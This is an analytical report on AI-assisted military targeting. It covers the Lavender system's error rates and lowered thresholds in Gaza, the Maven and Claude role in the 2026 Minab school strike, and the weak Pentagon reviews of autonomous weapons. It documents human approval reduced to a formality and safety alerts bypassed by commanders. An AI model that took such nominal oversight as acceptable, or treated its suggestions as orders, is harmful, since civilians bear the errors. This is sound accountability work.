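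*Kill Lists* (London Review of Books, September 2024) gives some independent support for the general picture. Its author, Sophia Goodfriend, writes that her own sources in Israeli intelligence confirmed the use of all three systems. A reservist she calls David said his surveillance unit became a targeting unit when the war began. People the unit had been watching, many of them uninvolved in Hamas's military operations, became possible targets. He said his commander wanted successes to show the military leadership, and the unit lowered its standards to get them.

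### What a 10% error rate leaves out

The 10% figure comes from a test early in the war. According to the officers, intelligence staff manually checked several hundred randomly chosen names and found that Lavender had correctly identified a link to Hamas in 90% of cases. If the same error rate applied to all 37,000 names, about 3,700 were wrong. With a sample of 300, sampling error alone would give a range of about 2,400 to 5,000.

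The lowered threshold is probably a bigger problem than chance. When the army lowered it, Lavender marked people who resembled known militants less closely, and more of them were presumably civilians. B. said that at times it began marking police officers and civil defence workers. A rate measured at one threshold is weak evidence of the rate at a lower one, and none of the officers mentioned a second test.

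The result also depends on what counted as correct. The source who had worked with the data scientists said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the people checking the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correctly identified militants. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

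Checking that a target was male could correct few of Lavender's errors. The army assumed that the armed groups had no women, so an officer could remove any woman on the list as an error, but the check let through every wrongly marked man. If women made up 5% of the people wrongly marked, a figure invented for illustration, removing them would reduce the share of errors on the list from 10% to about 9.5%.

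### The military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the account. In its reply to The Guardian, which also published the officers' claims, the IDF said it had no AI system that identified terrorists or predicted whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence about militants, not a list of people approved for attack. It said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently, and required commanders to assess each strike individually and reject it if the expected civilian harm was excessive. The IDF also denied having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

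The two accounts are partly compatible, because the military described what its directives required and the officers described what they did. An army can require an independent examination that some of its units reduce to one question.

The denial that any system made predictions is harder to accept. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a system that found "dangerous people" by comparing them with known militants. It had helped identify commanders of Hamas missile squads in 2021. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people made the final decisions. A database that only cross-references information would not need a threshold, though the lecture predates the war and doesn't show how officers used the system during it.

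### The Washington Post's account

A December 2024 Washington Post investigation, based on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, supports the claim that the military relaxed its checks. It also found that analysts took between three minutes and five hours to vet a target from Lavender or the Gospel, so 20 seconds was not the normal review time everywhere.

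Two people said that the military had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm one of Lavender's predictions, and that it reduced this to one when the war started. One soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without confirming the prediction. Another person said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target be male. "In the beginning of the war, they cut the work in half", this person said, and considered that acceptable in wartime, but objected that the military sometimes cut the rest of the work as well.

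The Post also describes face-recognition tools that matched photographs of people in their homes with images of known Hamas members. The matches seemed accurate, but some soldiers worried that nobody was checking whether the people were still active in Hamas. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) distinguishes between classifying someone as a militant and identifying a particular person as the one on the list. A perfect face match establishes only that the person is the one on the list, so if Lavender has wrongly classified the man with his brother's phone, face recognition will help the air force find him without correcting the error.

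About 300 soldiers worked around the clock in what the Post calls the "target factory". Spending half an hour on each of the 37,000 names would have taken a third of them about 23 eight-hour shifts each. That would have slowed the bombing considerably, and these analysts had other targets to vet, but it would have been possible. An officer who defended the quick approvals told Abraham that a junior militant wasn't worth the time.

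### Commanders and their thresholds

As Kahn and colleagues argue, the error that commanders accepted may matter more than how quickly officers approved targets. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch argued similarly in a later +972 Magazine article, calling the technology problematic but saying that people had decided how to use it.

In an example from Wolf's legal analysis, a system that marks only people who match every suspicious feature is right 99% of the time but misses half of the real militants. If the threshold is lowered to 90% of the features, the system marks more militants and more civilians. The law of war requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and Wolf argues that this duty covers the choice of features and threshold as well as the operator's check. Armies may weigh how much a precaution would hinder their operations, but they first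 need to know the error rate. Wolf uses Lavender as an illustration and does not assume that the reports about it are accurate.

With 37,000 names and a 10% error rate, even a reviewer who caught 80% of the errors would leave 740 wrong names on the list. Suppose a stricter threshold had marked 10,000 people, 1% of them wrongly (both figures are invented). It would have left only 100 wrong names without any reviewer, though it would also have omitted more than 23,000 real militants. Commanders face this choice when they set the threshold, but the officer approving a single name has no part in it.

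The civilian-harm limit probably mattered even more. At 15 civilians per target, 100 strikes could kill up to 1,500 civilians besides the targets. If ten of the targets were wrong, cancelling those strikes would spare at most 160 people, counting the ten misidentified. Lowering the limit to five would reduce the permitted number by 1,000. These are maximums, not estimates of actual deaths, but the policy would still have been very permissive even with perfect identification.

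The evidence for this limit is stronger than the evidence for the 20 seconds. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, describes an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October that allowed officers to endanger up to 20 people in each air strike. The reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, more than 25 of whom had helped to select or vet targets, according to Country News. The military acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October but said its forces had consistently followed the law. The monitoring group Airwars documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people, but its figures don't show which strikes targeted people Lavender had marked.

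The limit also constrained officers. B. said that after about a week it fell from 15 to five, which made attacks very difficult because officers could not bomb a house with a whole family inside. Commanders later raised it again. So for a short time, people above the approving officer stopped strikes that would otherwise have gone ahead, which checking that the target was a man usually did not do.

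This partly supports the view that oversight existed at a higher level. Commanders had the authority to change the rules, and one decision could affect thousands of cases, so they had less need to hurry. But they were also the source of the demand for targets, so they were not independent of it. B. said that on days without enough targets the army attacked people with lower scores, and that superiors shouted at officers to bring them more. Choosing a threshold is a form of control, but it acts as a check on the machine only if somebody is willing to raise the threshold when the results are bad.

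Commanders may also have lacked the information to see that the results were bad. According to the Post, an analyst could open the data behind a prediction, but reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. Without checks on whom the strikes had killed, commanders could not compare the 10% error rate with the strikes' actual results.

Senior commanders did not make every important choice. The officer who added about 1,200 people to the tracking system did so because the number of attacks had fallen, and he later said that such decisions "were not made at high levels". It is unclear who authorised each change in the score threshold.

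B. defended the machine, saying he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a serious argument, since soldiers acting in grief or anger might have marked more civilians than Lavender did. Wolf also sees no inherent reason why such a system should make more errors than people. But nobody has published a comparison for Gaza, and the same officers described a desire for revenge that influenced the machine's operating limits.

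Automation bias is a poor explanation for the officers' behaviour. In the Israeli experiment described earlier, military personnel were reluctant to follow a targeting system, but the officers using Lavender said their superiors expected them to treat its output almost as an order. Under this procedure, their approval was nominal for junior male suspects, and better-trained officers would still have had no instruction to look further.

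### What later investigations have added

Journalists, scholars and UN officials continued to discuss Lavender in 2025 and 2026 but added little evidence about how individual officers reviewed names. According to *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026), the UN Special Rapporteur on human rights in the Palestinian territories stated in June 2025 that the Israeli military had developed Lavender, the Gospel and "Where's Daddy?" to process data and generate lists of targets. The statement gave the claim official standing at the UN but provided no measurements of the systems' accuracy.

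*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that Lavender's 10% error rate, loose definitions of a target, and integration with other military systems together lowered the threshold for lethal force. In *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) ask whether programmers, procurement officers, operators, commanders or their superiors are criminally responsible when AI leads to a targeting mistake. If the officers' account is right, prosecuting only the person who approved the name would punish someone who had little influence over the list.

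Villar, in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (2026), argues that approving a machine-made target profile can be "nominal input", because the operator never understands the context well enough to judge whether an attack is lawful. This argument fits B.'s voice check much better than it fits an analyst who spends five hours on the intelligence behind a prediction. Such an analyst may understand the context well, and the Post's account suggests that some analysts did have hours, so the argument goes too far as a claim about every such system.

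South Africa's genocide case against Israel at the International Court of Justice raises the question of whether software made crucial targeting decisions. No court appears to have ruled on how officers used Lavender.

RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* (2024) concludes that outsiders cannot fully assess the reports without access to the IDF's systems. The most useful records would be the score threshold in force each day, when officers opened and approved each name, and which names they refused. Those records could show whether officers typically spent 20 seconds on each name, but not how many of the approved men were civilians, because the army reportedly stopped checking whom it had killed in strikes on junior targets.

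## The Minab school strike and the investigation that followed

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Classes were in progress, and more than 100 children died. The school stood beside a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and an American target database still listed the building as part of that base. The US military investigated the strike, but nine months later it had not published its findings.

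### Maven, Claude and the first 24 hours

American commanders relied on the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that combines intelligence with command and control. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to develop software that could identify objects in drone footage. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the system helped American and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and 13,000 in the first month. The first day's figure averages about one target every 86 seconds. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command and directed the American campaign, said in March that AI tools helped leaders decide faster than the enemy could react.

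Maven included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, which is in dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use. It is unclear how much Claude did. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* describes a smaller role: Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, and doesn't directly create targets. Both accounts may describe the same work, since a point of interest becomes a target once an officer accepts it.

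The list of about 1,000 suggestions is probably different from the list of just over 1,000 strikes, so the similar totals don't show an approval rate of nearly 100%. Central Command had reviewed targets before the war, and the public accounts don't show how many of the sites it struck came from Claude or how many suggestions officers turned down.

### How the school stayed on the target list

American planners develop targets from a central database called MIDB, which the Defense Intelligence Agency oversees. It dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation that The Decoder summarises. The automated replacement is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

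The Minab school building had once been part of the Guards' compound, and the Americans had classified it as a naval facility. By 2016, satellite images showed a fence between the school and the base and a separate school entrance, according to CNN reporting cited by Common Dreams. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool wasn't linked to the target database, so the note never reached the commanders. The analyst and others reviewed the building several times in all, but nobody corrected the database.

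According to the New York Times, intelligence officers are supposed to check old DIA data against newer imagery or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The DIA had traditionally focused more on Iran's missiles than its navy, which may be why a naval record went uncorrected for so long.

The imagery used for this target was reportedly seven years old, which would date it to around 2019. The fence had been up for about three years by then. Anyone who looked closely at it in the imagery could probably have seen that the school was separate, so the age of the imagery doesn't fully explain the mistake.

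Commanders can also ask for target vetting, an optional check on whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. It remains unclear whether Central Command requested vetting.

According to CNN's sources, cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, the Pentagon's target-development platform displayed alerts that old intelligence needed to be verified again. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that it contributed directly to the strike on the school. Middle East Eye, citing the New York Times, reports that officers at Central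 Command produced the coordinates from the DIA's outdated data.

According to CNN's sources, the alerts were about the age of the intelligence and did not show that a particular building had become a school. The 2019 note described what had changed at the site, but the people deciding on the strike never saw it. Adil Haque, a law professor at Rutgers, said the intelligence on many of the targets was more than a decade old. If so, many of them presumably carried the same alert, so it would not have helped a commander pick out the few dangerous cases.

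It was still a good reason to recheck the list, or at least to leave the oldest records until later. The commanders had the authority to do either, but like those in Gaza, they also wanted the targets.

People overrode the software when it flagged uncertainty, so automation bias doesn't describe this part of the story, though they may have trusted some other part of the system too much. The public accounts don't name the officer who approved the school as a target, and they don't establish what that officer saw on the screen or how long the decision took.

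### Who fired, and how many people died

President Trump told reporters on 7 March that the attack was "done by Iran". The next day, according to ProPublica, the open-source investigative group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school. The United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. An Israeli military spokesperson told Human Rights Watch that the military was not aware of any Israeli strikes in the area (*Investigate Iran School Attack as a War Crime*, 2026). Within two weeks of the attack, two American officials described preliminary findings of US responsibility to The Intercept (*Pentagon Report*, 2026). Trump nevertheless said on 24 June, "I don't think it was us."

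The prosecutor in Minab gave the most detailed count of the dead. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), an article from a small outlet hostile to the administration, reports his final figure as 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Of the 120 pupils, 73 were boys, although most reports call Shajareh Tayyebeh a girls' school.

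Other counts are higher. Cohen's July report for CNN, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites Iranian state media's count of 168 children and 14 adults. Iranian officials told Reuters that more than 175 children and teachers had died. A letter from US senators, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), cites reports that at least 175 people died, about 120 of them children. In March, OHCHR's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk statement* (2026) put the reported death toll at 168, including teachers and other staff. Iranian state media gave the same number for children alone, so someone may have mistaken a total for a count of children. The prosecutor's figure and the senators' letter agree on about 120 children.

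The number of missiles is also uncertain. Crust News reports two Tomahawks, while AP (2026), which reconstructed the strike, says only that there was at least one.

### What AI had to do with it

The New York Times reported in March that investigators had examined whether AI models or other technical tools were to blame, and that officials said new technology was unlikely to be the cause. The officials had a good argument, because an analyst had noticed the database error in 2019, years before anyone could have put Claude into a targeting system.

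Armed forces have also made similar mistakes without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that planners had used a flawed method to locate their intended target, and that the databases meant to catch such errors did not have the embassy's current location.

Critics reply that AI took away the time in which someone might have caught the error. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review intelligence and make sure targets are legitimate. He added that when a machine combines so much of the intelligence, a flaw in its design can do outsized damage.

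The figure of 86 seconds per target overstates this problem, because analysts could have started checking the school before the morning of the strike. The United States chose when to start the war, and the fence had been visible for about ten years. If a proper check took half an hour (a figure invented for illustration), checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 63 analysts. A military that spent weeks preparing for war could have done that.

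The military might have struggled to find the analysts, though. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. He also said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. The Wall Street Journal had warned that human review of lethal decisions was underfunded, and the Pentagon had scaled back its work on preventing civilian harm.

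The better version of the critics' argument is that software that lets a command strike 1,000 targets in a day creates a demand for 1,000 targets, and planners who need that many may accept old records they would otherwise have left for later. This fits the reported rush to supply targets. But Trump had made Iran's navy a top priority of the war, so a supposed naval facility might have been on a much shorter list too. The planners' ranking of targets would help to settle this, but it isn't public.

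In October, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's unpublished report blames flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and overreliance on AI, according to Crust News. This is the most important evidence that AI played a part. It doesn't necessarily contradict the officials who spoke in March, because people can rely too much on software that is working properly. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely performed as programmed. An officer who assumed that every site on Maven's screen had already been vetted would have relied too much on the system, even though the error came from an old database. The investigators may have meant something like this, or they may have found that Maven ranked the school highly, or that commanders cut the number of human reviewers because they expected software to do the work.

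The public evidence is enough to conclude that an American missile hit the school, that the targeting data were out of date, and that human approval failed to catch the error. The claim that commanders knowingly bypassed warnings depends on anonymous sources, although several of them gave CNN the same account. The public evidence does not yet show whether Claude or any other part of Maven suggested the school, raised its priority or had no effect on its selection, but Maven's records for that target might. Amnesty International's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* asks investigators to examine how the military may have used AI at each step, from gathering intelligence to deciding on the strike.

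More automation might have prevented the mistake. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. Archived copies of the school's website show that the school was next to the Guards' compound (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). An alert that a school was using the building would have been much harder to dismiss than one about the age of a file, though someone would still have had to act on it.

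### The review that nobody ordered

After a strike, the US military normally carries out a battle damage assessment in three stages. The first two establish basic facts, such as whether the weapon hit its intended target and what damage it did. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant satellite imagery and other intelligence to work out what happened and how the strike affected the wider mission.

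For Minab, the military finished the first two stages within a week, and their findings indicated that the United States was responsible. By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for a noteworthy strike.

A US official gave CNN a different explanation, saying that a separate investigation had replaced the third stage because the case needed someone independent of Central Command and of every agency that might have had a role in the strike. This explanation has some merit, because the DIA is responsible for the database that contained the error, and its analysts would have been examining their own agency's failure. But the third stage doesn't assign blame, and one of the sources said both inquiries could have run at the same time, with the DIA's work serving as evidence for the investigator.

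The same source said senior leaders feared a repeat of 2025, when a DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities had "obliterated" the country's capabilities. The assessment angered the White House and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and the agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. The claim about motive comes from one anonymous person, but any officer who knew what had happened to Kruse had a reason not to request another assessment that might embarrass the president.

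### The investigation

The day after the strike, Hegseth criticised "stupid rules of engagement" that he said had hindered American forces in earlier wars, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Hegseth vows thorough probe of school strike that Trump blamed on Iran*. He announced the full investigation on 13 March. He assigned it to a general from outside Central Command, whom the Pentagon has not named. An official told NPR that the investigation would take months and include interviews with everyone involved, from the planners to those who carried out the strike (Michigan Public, 2026).

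The general submitted findings to Central Command in April. In May, Cooper told Congress that the inquiry was nearly finished (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In June, senators tried to use the annual defence bill to force the report's release. Their draft would withhold three-quarters of the travel budget of Hegseth's office (Bloomberg Government, *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls' School Strike*, 2026) until he handed over unredacted investigations into civilian harm, including the one on Minab (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026).

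On 13 July, more than two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified version of the findings that the public could also read and a plan to prevent another such strike, both within a week. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was ongoing.

| Date in 2026 | Reported state of the investigation | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April | The general submits findings to Central Command | Cohen |
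| 19 May | Cooper says the investigation is "coming to an end" | Bloomberg Government |
| June | Congress has no report, though the military is believed to have finished it in May | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution |
| 13 July | "The investigation is ongoing" | Stewart and Ali |
| 15 October | Nearly finished for months, but no release before 3 November at the earliest | Crust News |
| 26 November | Still unreleased | O'Connor |

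The official who spoke to CNN said the delay after April was needed to examine the case further, because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. The Los Angeles Times's findings about the databases make this believable. Cooper gave a different reason in May, calling the investigation "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base. That description is hard to reconcile with the fence and the separate entrance. An active base next door could explain why American forces were attacking the area, but not why they aimed at the school.

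Other militaries have been slow too. Britain's Ministry of Defence took until 2004 to publish its findings on the Tornado shot down in March 2003. But the Pentagon released an unclassified version of its report on Iran Air 655 in August 1988, less than seven weeks after the USS Vincennes shot the airliner down. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told Cooper at a hearing in May that the military used to acknowledge such mistakes quickly, even when it needed longer to work out how to prevent them.

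The investigator, an outside general, had some independence. But the general sent the report to Central Command, whose officers had prepared and approved the target, and the command kept it. According to Cohen's sources, it allowed only a handful of officers to see what the interviews had revealed. An investigator who cannot publish the findings or send them directly to Congress depends on the people under investigation to share them with anyone else.

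This secrecy may have been dangerous while the war continued, because commanders still choosing targets in Iran could have used the interview material to avoid similar mistakes. They didn't need to wait for a finished report, since one of CNN's sources said that officials "knew within days how the mistake happened". The obvious response was to recheck every target that depended on old data. Public accounts don't establish whether Central Command did this before the number of targets struck reached 13,000 in late March.

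Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a person or a machine decides. That may be too strong, because a check afterwards can't save the people already killed, but it was the only way to find out whether the rest of the target list had the same fault.

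### The UN's findings and the midterm elections

The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran was the first official body to publish conclusions. In September it found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab, according to Crust News. The mission said that the school was "clearly identifiable" and that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The accusation depends on the finding about negligence, because an honest mistake is not ordinarily a war crime. That finding is easier to defend if commanders did bypass warnings that their data were old, though lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. "Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal court would require. The State Department said it did not consider the report credible.

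The mission could not make the Pentagon hand over Maven's records or order American officers to testify. The general presumably had far better access, but his conclusions have reached the public only through leaks.

On 15 October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect the report to be published until after the midterm elections on 3 November. A policy analyst quoted by Common Dreams concluded that the administration did not want to remind voters of the children's deaths. A delay tied to election day is strong evidence of a political motive, but the election can't have been the only obstacle, because the Pentagon still had not released the report more than three weeks after the vote. Until it does, outsiders can't check what the investigators meant by overreliance on AI or whether the military has corrected it.

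## The Pentagon's own reviewers of autonomous weapons

The general who investigated the Minab strike began work after the children were dead, but the Pentagon also employs people who are supposed to examine weapons and advise commanders before anyone fires. Their main rules for autonomous weapons are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Ash Carter, then the deputy defense secretary, issued the first version in 2012. The directive is department policy, not law, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

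### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The directive's central rule requires weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack. Requiring approval of every target would have banned the autonomous weapons that the rule covers.

The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that judgment here means a person's broader involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. Suppose a commander sends a drone into a valley for two hours to attack any enemy tank it finds. The commander has to assess the valley and the law before launch, but nobody has to see the tanks. The drone must stay within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request more input from an operator.

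Human Rights Watch criticised the department in 2023 for keeping the 2012 phrase without resolving its ambiguity. A flexible standard makes sense because a ship's crew facing a missile has seconds to decide, while a planner choosing a bridge to bomb has days. But the directive doesn't specify what level is appropriate in either case, so a reviewer who thinks a weapon leaves people too little control has no threshold to cite.

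### Who reviews a weapon, and which weapons they never see

Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They check, among other things, that the design limits the risk to people and objects that are not targets, that testers have tried the weapon in realistic conditions, and that lawyers have reviewed it. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially.

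*Semi-autonomous* weapons, which engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, are exempt from review by these officials. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, so a missile sent to attack it is semi-autonomous. A drone sent to attack any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a model of tank is not a specific group.

The definition doesn't set a minimum for how carefully the operator must choose. If an officer accepted each of a machine's suggestions after 20 seconds, as one did in Gaza, the weapon that struck those targets would still appear to count as semi-autonomous. So nominal approval can be enough to exempt a weapon from senior review. The directive does require displays that help operators make informed decisions, but these three officials would not check them.

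Other exemptions cover operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles and ships, or deployed drones against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target equipment rather than people. Non-lethal weapons that disable equipment without physical force, such as jammers, are exempt too. The exemption for defending bases probably covers the Patriot, which shot down two allied aircraft in 2003. The review takes place years before any attack, so defenders' need to react quickly doesn't justify skipping it.

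In cases of "urgent military need", any one of the four officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The directive places no time limit on the waiver. The separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality still apply.

Experts and advocates told Breaking Defense that the 2023 revision made the review process clearer without adding major limits on developing autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has revealed little about which weapons have gone through the review. Without a list of refusals or required changes, outsiders can't tell whether it is strict in practice or a formality.

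### Why Maven falls largely outside the directive

The directive does not apply to systems that "are not weapon systems". Maven suggests targets, and other equipment delivers the bomb. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants Congress to set minimum requirements for human involvement, similarly says that the algorithm finds targets and people decide what to do with them.

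Even if the department treated Maven as part of a weapon, the senior officials would probably not have to review it. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon can identify potential targets, point them out to an operator and rank them, as long as the operator controls which targets to engage. Maven would then be subject to the testing rules but not the senior review.

This leaves a large part of military AI outside the Pentagon's best-known safeguard. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said in a sworn declaration that American forces had used AI to deploy over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, as Task & Purpose reported in *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*. That is one target every 173 seconds on average. David Deptula, a retired general who planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told the same outlet that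 what matters is whether AI supports or controls the targeting process, and whether people keep "appropriate human judgment". His distinction is sound in principle, but the Gaza and Minab cases suggest that software can formally play a supporting role while a person adds very little.

*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. That would require a new definition. Developers can also change software such as Maven far more often than manufacturers change a missile, and three of the Pentagon's most senior officials could not review every update. They could still approve the uses and the permitted error rates, and leave the updates to testers.

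### Whether the Pentagon revised the directive in 2026

President Trump ordered a revision of Directive 3000.09 on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and required a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline. No revised text appears to be public, so outsiders can examine only the 2023 version. Congress may know more, because a 2023 law requires the secretary to notify the defense committees of any change within 30 days and explain it.

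In his memorandum, Trump blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI. He also calls for rigorous testing and for systems that people can monitor and correct, so the order alone doesn't show that the new directive will be weaker.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, feared that it would be. In a letter to Hegseth dated 12 June, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would prevent harm if it compressed testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. Most of his argument was military. He argued that a hastily fielded weapon might fire on American or allied troops, and that an enemy might trick it into doing so, hoping that the host country would expel American forces. He asked for answers by 26 June.

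### The other internal checks

Four other groups can examine the department's weapons or how it uses them, but none has a general power to veto an attack.

| Reviewer | What it can stop | Who can dismiss its head |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Military lawyers | A failed legal review should block a weapon; commanders can reject advice on an attack | The president; in February 2025 Hegseth announced the dismissals |
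| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Can reject test plans; by law, a major programme needs the director's report before full production | The president, who must give Congress the reasons |
| Civilian-harm staff | Nothing; they advise and analyse | Their commanders and the secretary |
| Inspector general | Nothing directly; investigates and reports | The president, with 30 days' notice to Congress |

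#### Military lawyers

Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, Joseph Berger and Charles Plummer, on 21 February 2025. *'People Are Very Scared'* (Military.com, 2025) reports that the Navy's top lawyer had already left and that Lia Reynolds, the officer doing his job, stayed. Some accounts, including ABA Journal's, nevertheless count three dismissals.

Hegseth said he wanted lawyers who gave "sound constitutional advice" and did not try to be "roadblocks to anything", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will TJAG Firings Diminish the Import of Military Legal Advice?*. He also promised to open up the selection of the dismissed lawyers' successors. ABC 17 News reports that a week before Berger's dismissal, a right-wing social media account accused him of breaking Hegseth's rules against diversity programmes. The Army denied the accusation.

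Democratic senators called the dismissals illegal. A statute quoted by the Office of Senator Hirono forbids anyone in the department to interfere with the Army's top lawyer in giving independent advice to the Army's leaders, and gives similar protection to lawyers who advise commanders. Nearly identical laws cover the other services. It is debatable whether a dismissal counts as interference, since the quoted text protects the lawyers' advice, not their jobs. But an officer who knows why the last two heads lost their posts has a reason to soften the advice.

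Hegseth was right that lawyers advise and commanders decide, but a lawyer who calls an order unlawful is bound to look like a roadblock to the person who gave it. In response to the dismissals, more than 30 former military lawyers formed a working group to warn that the department was dismantling its normal legal safeguards.

Lawyers were a limited check even before 2025. In *JAGs Alone Can't Defend Rule of Law*, Maurer (2025) argues that institutional obstacles prevent lawyers in tactical units from guarding against misuse of the military. Fewer lawyers may also be available now. In September 2025, AP reported that Hegseth had approved lending up to 600 military lawyers to the Justice Department as temporary immigration judges.

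#### Operational testers

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to fool them. In May 2025, Hegseth cut the office from about 94 staff to 46: 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He also ended its contractor support. The department said an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. The department expected the cuts to save about $300 million a year.

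Each service also runs its own tests, so the complaint about duplication is reasonable. But a service that has asked for a weapon and paid for it wants it to pass, and Congress created the director's office in 1983 to provide a judgment from outside the services.

Rare errors also take many tests to find. To be 95% confident that a weapon picks the wrong target no more than once in 1,000 attempts, testers need about 3,000 attempts without an error. (If the error rate is *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*.) A substantial change to the algorithm can make some of those results obsolete. The directive encourages simulations, which make repeated tests cheaper, but they can include only the tricks and surroundings that somebody thought of.

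#### Civilian-harm staff

These analysts study where civilians live and work, advise commanders on how to avoid hitting them, and examine what went wrong after a strike. Congress gave the programme a legal basis in 2022 by requiring a central office, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. About 200 people across the military did this work, about 30 of them at the center.

The Pentagon moved to close the programme in early 2025. Former staff told ProPublica in 2026 that about 90% of it was gone. A team of ten at Central Command had shrunk to one, although the command later refilled a handful of posts. Hegseth has argued that restrictive rules held American forces back in earlier wars. The former staff reply that hitting the wrong building wastes a weapon and creates enemies. A full team might not have caught the database error behind the Minab strike, but noticing a school next to a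 naval base was close to its core task.

The new drone organisations may not have anyone doing this work. Gallego asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops such weapons, had any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

#### The inspector general

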